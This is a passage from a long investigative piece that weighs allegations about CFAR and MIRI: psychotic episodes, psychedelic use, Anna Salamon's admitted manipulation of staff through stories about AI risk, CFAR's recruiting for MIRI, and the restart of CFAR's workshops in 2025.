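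PhoenixFriend also wrote that nobody at CFAR gatherings could tell whether workplace rules or private party rules applied, and that the answer depended on a person's social standing. In this account, a guest might be enjoying a party, being interviewed or standing trial. Sabien said he had never felt this confusion, but he agreed that CFAR "absolutely blurred the line" between workshops, the parties afterwards and alumni events, some of them more exclusive than others. He thought CFAR was ten times more likely than an ordinary startup to leave someone confused in this way, and he could easily imagine a junior colleague feeling anxious where he had noticed nothing.

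### Psychosis and psychedelics

Scott Alexander had claimed that Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, substantially helped to bring on psychotic episodes in specific people. After interviewing many of those involved, Alexander wrote that he had been wrong and apologised to Vassar and Taylor. PhoenixFriend's list included at least four people who had psychotic episodes but had not listened to Vassar's ideas about the corruption of society, and who had "worked in some capacity with the CFAR/MIRI team".

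Tyre knew of no current or former CFAR employee who had had a psychotic episode, while working there or afterwards. Sabien pointed out that CFAR used five or ten volunteers at a time, month after month, so PhoenixFriend might have been counting among the 500 people closest to the two organisations. He could not think of anyone who had worked directly with him for more than 20 hours and had a psychotic break. Neither answer contradicts PhoenixFriend if the four people PhoenixFriend counted were volunteers or MIRI staff. The early worker whom Salamon mentioned does not refute Tyre either, because Tyre arrived later and Salamon did not say that the person was psychotic. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor also counted people in the surrounding circle, and said that most people around the two organisations had no such breakdown.

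In a separate discussion of the risk to workshop participants, one commenter doubted that the rationalists' temperament could explain the number of breakdowns, because the trigger, when it was not just drugs, usually seemed to be a rationality idea or technique. The commenter wanted the community to investigate such cases and post warnings. Someone from CFAR replied that about 1,800 people had attended its events of four and a half days or longer, and that they knew of two full-blown manic or psychotic episodes among them. CFAR would not necessarily have heard about every case.

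The other dispute was about psychedelics. PhoenixFriend wrote that their use was common among CFAR's leaders and spread to other staff by imitation, "if not actual institutional encouragement". Scholl replied that some staff had used psychedelics and had surely mentioned it in private, but that CFAR never advocated them. He said that CFAR emphasised to mentors and instructors in training that psychedelics often harm people, and asked whether anyone from CFAR's first few years could confirm that the same norm applied then.

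Kingsley, who had joined earlier, knew of no major pressure to take psychedelics. He recalled that CFAR heavily discouraged staff from discussing them at workshops, and perhaps banned it. Sabien remembered a colleague once speaking quietly about a psychedelic experience outside work. Sabien also remembered several occasions when guests or volunteers raised the subject and staff immediately shut it down. Salamon and the two executive directors had never told Tyre that they had taken psychedelics. He remembered Salamon saying forcefully that the drugs were destabilising.

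Two commenters gave PhoenixFriend some support. One recalled that an acquaintance who talked a lot with CFAR people in 2016–2017 had said CFAR could not legally recommend LSD, "but...". The commenter had forgotten the rest of the sentence. The other had been a guest instructor at one workshop and was often at CFAR events in 2014–2015. This commenter said that what they had seen or heard then confirmed three of the allegations, including the one about psychedelics, but remembered few details. Kingsley replied that this commenter had not worked at CFAR, and suggested that they had mostly seen one exceptionally bad working relationship, between Salamon and a colleague, and taken it as typical.

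A reader cautioned that people may hide behaviour from colleagues who would disapprove of it, and those colleagues can then honestly report that they saw nothing. Sabien said this had happened with Brent Dill, who rarely misbehaved in front of him, while others assumed Sabien already knew. The same may be true of drug use, since colleagues had reason not to confide in Kingsley, who considers recreational psychedelic use immoral, or in Tyre, who does not drink alcohol. But both men would have known what CFAR told its workshop staff, and all the former employees who answered agreed on that point. Their accounts are therefore fairly strong evidence that CFAR did not officially encourage drug use, but much weaker evidence of what leaders did in private.

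### How Salamon revised her reply

Salamon's published answer to PhoenixFriend was her second attempt. In the first, she tried to be welcoming and stressed what she thought was true in the allegations more than her disagreements. A colleague who asked to see the draft called it "pretty misleading" and wanted her to be louder and clearer about where she thought PhoenixFriend was wrong, because other people's names were attached to CFAR too, and strangers skimming her reply might think worse of them than they deserved.

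She found this reasonable and added more disagreement and detail, though probably less than the colleague wanted. She worried that the new version would discourage someone who was already finding it hard to speak. She also thought that, although many of the comment's details were off, PhoenixFriend had seen real things at CFAR that many of the downvoters had not seen and would not expect.

Her admissions about debugging and deference are more credible because she kept them in this revision. Her denials are harder to interpret because, although she says they were sincere, a colleague's concern for CFAR's reputation influenced how prominently she stated them.

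The other replies are also limited. Tyre answered only the first few allegations as a sample, because answering them all would have been exhausting. Sabien went through nearly all of them and said he felt free to speak because nobody at CFAR had ever asked him to sign a non-disclosure agreement. But he said he was choosing to keep many thoughts and opinions to himself, under an unspoken truce in which he and CFAR did not speak badly of each other.

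## AI-risk urgency, recruitment for MIRI and Salamon's account of her own leadership

PhoenixFriend also alleged that when Salamon came to expect powerful AI sooner, a "herd" of employees and volunteers deferred to her almost overnight, and that she put substantial pressure on the team to act as if the shorter timelines were right. Sabien wrote that he had not experienced this but did not rule it out. He was on the staff throughout 2017, when Taylor says the leaders' expectations changed, so he would probably have experienced open pressure on everyone, but he might not have known about private pressure on junior colleagues.

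Tyre had MIRI's urgent story in mind when he compared the pressure around these organisations with Leverage's. But Salamon, who led CFAR and also did work for MIRI, felt urgency at CFAR too. In *What's going on at CFAR?* she recalled how she had felt at its workshops before 2020: "I was scared about AI risk, all the time. I was in an emergency."

In a 2021 comment, Taylor wrote that many people were frightened about the world ending soon, and that this was mistaken and bad for their health. She had earlier published a post arguing that people grossly distorted the evidence on AI timelines. Salamon had commented that Taylor wrote it in a "triggered" state of mind. Taylor thought this quite likely, given what had happened to her, but stood by the argument. One reader, who expected AI much sooner than Taylor did, shared some of her sense that people's thinking about timelines was confused.

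### What Salamon meant by "corruption"

Salamon gave her fullest account of how she had used the danger from AI to steer her staff in an exchange about whether CFAR had been corrupt in 2017. A commenter asked how she could agree with a post whose author thought it had been, when she was one of its leaders at the time. She replied that she had come to see she had been "doing it wrong". A reader then asked what "corrupt" meant here, and a CFAR board member also asked her to clarify.

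She began by saying, as the board member wanted her to, that nobody had embezzled CFAR's money or spent it on personal goods. She also guessed that if reasonable observers could watch everything that happened at American nonprofits at least as large and long-lived as CFAR, they would put CFAR in the less corrupt half. The board member had pointed out that if she called someone tall, people would assume she meant taller than most.

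Salamon wrote that she had instead meant that CFAR fell far short of the sincere attempt to improve people's reasoning that a bright 12-year-old reader of LessWrong might expect from adults trying to save the world. She said staff told themselves that their reasoning served rationality, the reduction of existential risk or at least CFAR, but this was less true than they believed. She also said that she had often been defensive and power-seeking, that many colleagues had deferred to her against their own better reasoning, and that "we fled from facts where we should not have". In her view, this wasted good people's time and money and made work on rationality look unrewarding, although CFAR had never checked what a simpler attempt would achieve.

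She thought such behaviour was common, and that CFAR's staff had mostly picked it up by copying how other institutions handled management and publicity. She described the corruption with two terms from Wikipedia's article on the subject. It was "systemic" rather than individual, and it involved "abuse of discretion", meaning that people trusted the judgments of CFAR's leaders, who formed them badly.

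But she said much of it had come through her personally. She had manipulated the staff by telling them stories about how the world would be "more saved" if they did one thing or another. She told different people different stories, watched how they responded and used what she learned to make up new ones. She also hoarded information so that colleagues could not pull CFAR's plans in directions she had not predicted. She said she had never told them anything she believed to be false. She blamed her poor judgment mainly on "narrative addiction", her term for a habit connected with these stories about saving the world. She thought others went along partly because they hoped she was doing good, partly because it was easier and made everyone feel important, and partly because nobody was fully conscious of it.

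A leader can manipulate people without lying to them, and a possible catastrophe makes this fairly easy. Suppose she wants two employees to give up a weekend for a workshop. She tells one that a future MIRI researcher may be among the guests, and the other that the techniques may help people think clearly in a crisis. Both statements can be true. If human survival is at stake, even a small chance of helping seems to outweigh a weekend, and neither employee can check the claim, because the benefit would come years later, if at all. They also can't easily think of a better use of their time if the leader has withheld information they would need. Managers properly give different people different reasons all the time, but on Salamon's account, she was manipulating people because she chose her words to steer them more than she let on.

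In 2025 Salamon described a similar habit in dealing with the public. She used to claim, more or less, that CFAR was run in the best or most rational way. When someone publicly suggested an improvement, she felt she had to adopt it, refute it or stop such criticism from recurring, for example by withholding information about how CFAR worked. She also panicked when public discussion cast doubt on CFAR, because she believed many staff would lose morale.

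Salamon's confession deserves considerable weight, because it is detailed about her methods and damaging to her. It also fits PhoenixFriend's complaint about pressure over timelines, though it does not mention timelines. But she gave no example of a story she had told, or of what anyone did because of it, so readers could not judge how often this happened or how much it harmed people. Her guess about CFAR's rank among nonprofits is much weaker evidence, because she could not have watched the others on video either, and she offered the guess after a board member had asked her to clear up the confusion.

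The word "systemic" also fits poorly with an account in which so much depended on one person. Salamon seems to have wanted readers to see a common pattern without looking for someone to blame. She worried that her admissions would make good colleagues look bad, when many of them had made sacrifices at her request. She said she had resisted seeing these patterns for most of the previous six years. The "doublethink" she found in herself, she added, did the most to convince her that Taylor had a point. Taylor, who had been talking with her that year, thought her plans to do things differently were a good sign but doubted that she was yet willing and able to fix the community's problems herself.

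### CFAR as a recruiting ground for MIRI

The same commenter guessed that CFAR was by then about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years, with an ambiguous period during the pandemic, but no longer was. MIRI had abandoned the research CFAR had most been trying to help it recruit for.

Sabien wrote that most of CFAR's effort and teaching in 2015–2018 did not serve MIRI's recruitment. But CFAR ran some programmes for that purpose, such as the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, and looked out for promising people at its ordinary workshops. The 2015 summer programme lasted nearly three weeks and was "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI", according to a source quoted in *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Some CFAR staff then started the AIRCS workshops, which were much like CFAR's usual ones but for computer scientists who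 might work on MIRI's projects. Sabien recalled that AIRCS began as a fairly independent project and became one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. MIRI paid the direct expenses and lent researchers to help run the workshops.

CFAR was open about much of this. Its 2019 public question session, *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, included among its suggested topics why CFAR did so much recruiting and education for AI alignment research, and why it would not be happy doing only that. A former colleague of Salamon's wrote in 2025 that the AIRCS website had stated the purpose and that, as far as they knew, most or all guests had passed a technical interview before being invited.

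This colleague described the workshops as part of an extended job interview. Staff and guests assessed each other, and guests also absorbed some of the culture of MIRI and the rationalists. About a quarter of the programme was circling. Staff might spend days in deep personal conversation with someone, trying to help, and then decide fairly quickly in a meeting to reject them. The colleague said this could feel callous but thought the staff had handled it well overall, and knew of no guest whom the staff had exploited or treated badly. By this account, most guests had a good experience, and those who did not mainly felt they had wasted their time. The colleague acknowledged that they might have missed problems, and a guest who still hoped for a job would have had reason not to mention any.

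Recruitment also brought in money for CFAR's other work. Salamon wrote in 2025 that a large majority of CFAR's donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in other ways. CFAR therefore had a financial reason, as well as a moral one, to connect its work with the danger from AI.

### How far the two organisations were distinct

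Sabien had worked for about three years at each organisation, and it bothered him that people wrote "CFAR/MIRI" as if they were one. He granted that they had a common origin, some of the same people and, for many years, neighbouring offices. Most of MIRI's staff had attended a CFAR workshop and had at least one debugging session with someone from CFAR, which offered these sessions for a while. But he denied that the typical employee of one often dealt with the typical employee of the other, that the two organisations followed a single plan, or that their cultures and daily work were alike.

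Someone at MIRI mostly agreed with Sabien but thought the two staffs had mixed fairly often at the shared lunch table. They also thought the two organisations' retreats differed less than Sabien had said, because MIRI's researchers had tried circling at theirs too. Sabien replied that most of MIRI's staff almost never sat at that table, and that circling made up perhaps 3% of the character of a CFAR retreat. Salamon agreed with Sabien about MIRI and CFAR. She added that Taylor had also written about the community around them, whose ideology both organisations had helped to shape.

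Her agreement confused a reader, who asked how the organisations could be so different if one was a funnel into the other. After Sabien explained the history, the reader said that Salamon's "not true now" had been misleading, probably unintentionally, because outsiders wanted to know about the years in question. Both claims can be true, since a recruiter can be quite unlike the employer it serves. Sabien's argument is a good reason not to treat Taylor's account of secrecy at MIRI as evidence about life at CFAR. It is a weaker reason to distinguish the two on urgency, because AIRCS existed to bring people to MIRI's projects.

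### What Salamon wrote about emergencies

By October 2021 Salamon was describing changes in how CFAR worked. It was paying more people by the hour, so that nobody felt obliged to fill time with vaguely CFAR-like activity, and offering staff and trained instructors money and its venue for their own projects. She wrote that it was also taking more care not to organise people into "a common imagined narrative one must pretend to believe".

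Salamon took up the wider problem in two LessWrong posts in the spring of 2022, *Narrative Syncing* and another about why CFAR had not got farther with an art of rationality. She was not satisfied with either, according to a footnote in CFAR's September 2025 announcement of new workshops. According to the same footnote, she had something of an existential crisis in 2020, when she began to worry that her work for CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI involved too much of a strategy for getting large numbers of people to "sync up". She later credited Michael Vassar, among others, with helping to change her mind.

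That July she addressed urgency in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022). People had told her they had put parts of their lives on hold because of AI, and she proposed two tests for whether this made sense. The first was how long the emergency would last. Skipping sleep may help someone with five hours to solve a problem, but not someone with a year. The second was how well people understood what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage may sensibly work long hours at a mind-numbing job, because they know the money will solve the problem. She argued that people who do not know what would help should keep their general abilities, since almost any of them might turn out to matter.

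Salamon thought AI might well kill everyone, and she would not have been too surprised if the most dangerous period was only a couple of years away, or more than thirty. She wanted people to keep their friendships, hobbies and hopes of having children, and she was alarmed by how many had told her that they had lost the ability to have serious interests because of effective altruism or AI safety work. This advice depended less on timelines than on her belief that nobody accurately understood how to make AI safe, so it also applies to people who expect AI very soon, as long as they accept that they do not know how to make it safe.

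One reader who reviewed the post said emergencies appealed to them because in a fire every move is forced, so there are no awkward choices. The reader added that anyone who can convince others that their cause is an emergency can immediately get a lot of effort from them. Salamon's post is mostly about people who decide for themselves to make sacrifices, and much less about leaders who ask for them, which was the problem she had described in 2021.

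CFAR also held a post-mortem on its work. In a later LessWrong exchange, one attendee thought that all but one of the people there had worked at CFAR in some sense. Someone who had not been invited disputed this, and said that time spent on such reflection was wasted if it produced no improvements that outsiders could see. The attendee thought this was fair.

### The new workshops

CFAR ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, then did little else in public until a small experimental workshop in June 2025. That September it announced two full pilot workshops. CFAR advised people with a history of mania, hypomania or psychosis not to come, or at least to talk to their psychiatrist first. It also asked guests not to bring cannabis or other recreational drugs. Salamon knew of a participant in about 2018 who had got cannabis from another guest without the staff's knowledge,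 which apparently set off a manic or psychotic episode. As in the past, participants could ask for a refund if they decided two weeks after returning home that the workshop had not been worth it.

In *Adele Lopez's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter Lopez wrote that the rationalists were blasé about the amount of psychosis among them, and that CFAR's leaders had not responded appropriately. Salamon said she had spent perhaps 200 hours over 15 years trying to understand the problem, and agreed that more people should take an interest in it.

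Other changes dealt with urgency about AI risk. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, published that December, Salamon wrote that she used to judge guests largely by whether they might do good AI safety work, give money or spread the rationalists' culture, and that she had been too tired to care much about anything else they could do. A former instructor's comment on the post supports part of her account. The instructor recalled that some colleagues in CFAR's early years worked there because they thought it was their best way to reduce existential risk.

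Salamon wrote that CFAR no longer aimed to recruit for AI safety or to improve AI policy. It would not ask staff or guests to sacrifice their well-being on the grounds that this might somehow help with AI. Many staff had worked 60 hours a week or more before 2020, so all instructors were now very part-time, and CFAR was no longer most people's only source of income or meaning. She thought this would make it easier to question the work or close CFAR. Her other reason, besides burnout, was that people who practise deferring to instructors in the hope of some distant benefit may later defer to someone running a cult, and she said she spoke "from experience".

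In a footnote, Salamon returned to the techniques behind the complaints about debugging. She still liked them when people used them freely on themselves, but thought they were "iffy at best" for helping a colleague "stretch themselves harder" for a project the helper was invested in. The footnote covers much of what she had regretted about debugging in 2021, and adds that the person doing the debugging might have wanted more work from the other.

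She wrote that the problem of power over guests "looks solved", based mainly on a workshop in November 2025 and a tiny pilot before it. Guests had especially liked a three-and-a-half-hour session in which they took turns directing and assisting each other, whereas similar exercises had once left many feeling hurried or attacked. One instructor reportedly liked the guests for the first time "instead of feeling at war". He later said he had exaggerated, and had always basically liked people but felt pressure to represent CFAR and its skills. These signs are encouraging, but they come mostly from staff and from exit surveys, which would miss later harm. CFAR listed the effect of its techniques on health as unresolved, because some staff thought the old workshops had made it harder, or at least no easier, for people to exercise or to learn slowly from textbooks.

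Salamon was also in charge again, and when a reader asked who was leading the new CFAR, she answered, "I'm executive director; the buck stops with me." She said she had once assumed that leading meant asking people to distrust their own sense of what was worth doing. Now she wanted everyone at CFAR to do only what they cared about and what made sense to them. She promised to review her principles every three months and announce any change.

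### Sabien's warning

Sabien wrote publicly that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going to the new workshops, because he did not trust some of the team to look after people in a vulnerable state. In June 2022 he had told at least one team member not to take part in anything of the kind, and had received no reply. He said that some staff at the old workshops had agendas, often unspoken, that could take priority over a guest's interests. He thought this had caused no problem for at least 95% of guests. One reader asked for details because CFAR could hardly answer such a general charge, but Sabien said he was being as specific as he could.

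Salamon disagreed. She said she had always felt a duty of care and had generally told guests when she had an agenda relevant to her dealings with them, such as recruiting for AI safety. She said the mistake she had been trying to correct was in how CFAR set up a community and got people to share a story, not in how it treated individuals. Sabien replied that she had claimed several times before to have found and fixed the problems, and that believing her had hurt him.

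Salamon's admissions in 2021 do not settle this, because they were about manipulating staff, whereas Sabien was now talking about guests. In her post that December, she wrote that she and some colleagues wanted to do something "to" their guests and valued them partly for their usefulness. This partly supports Sabien, but it does not show that anyone hid this from the guests. Another critic thought that CFAR had often damaged people's thinking by giving newcomers too little say in the group's story, and that fixing one instance at a time had not helped. Salamon agreed that the problem was hard to patch. She wrote that this was more or less why the restart had taken five years, why she called the new workshops pilots, and why she might still give up.

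CFAR's finances made these promises somewhat harder to keep. In December 2025 it had about $129,000, enough for four months, and wanted another $200,000 to get comfortably through 2026. It could no longer appeal to donors by offering to recruit for MIRI. Salamon wrote that if the new approach could not pay for itself, she would close CFAR rather than return to the old one. CFAR was still operating in 2026 and advertised another workshop in the Bay Area, from 30 September to 4 October.
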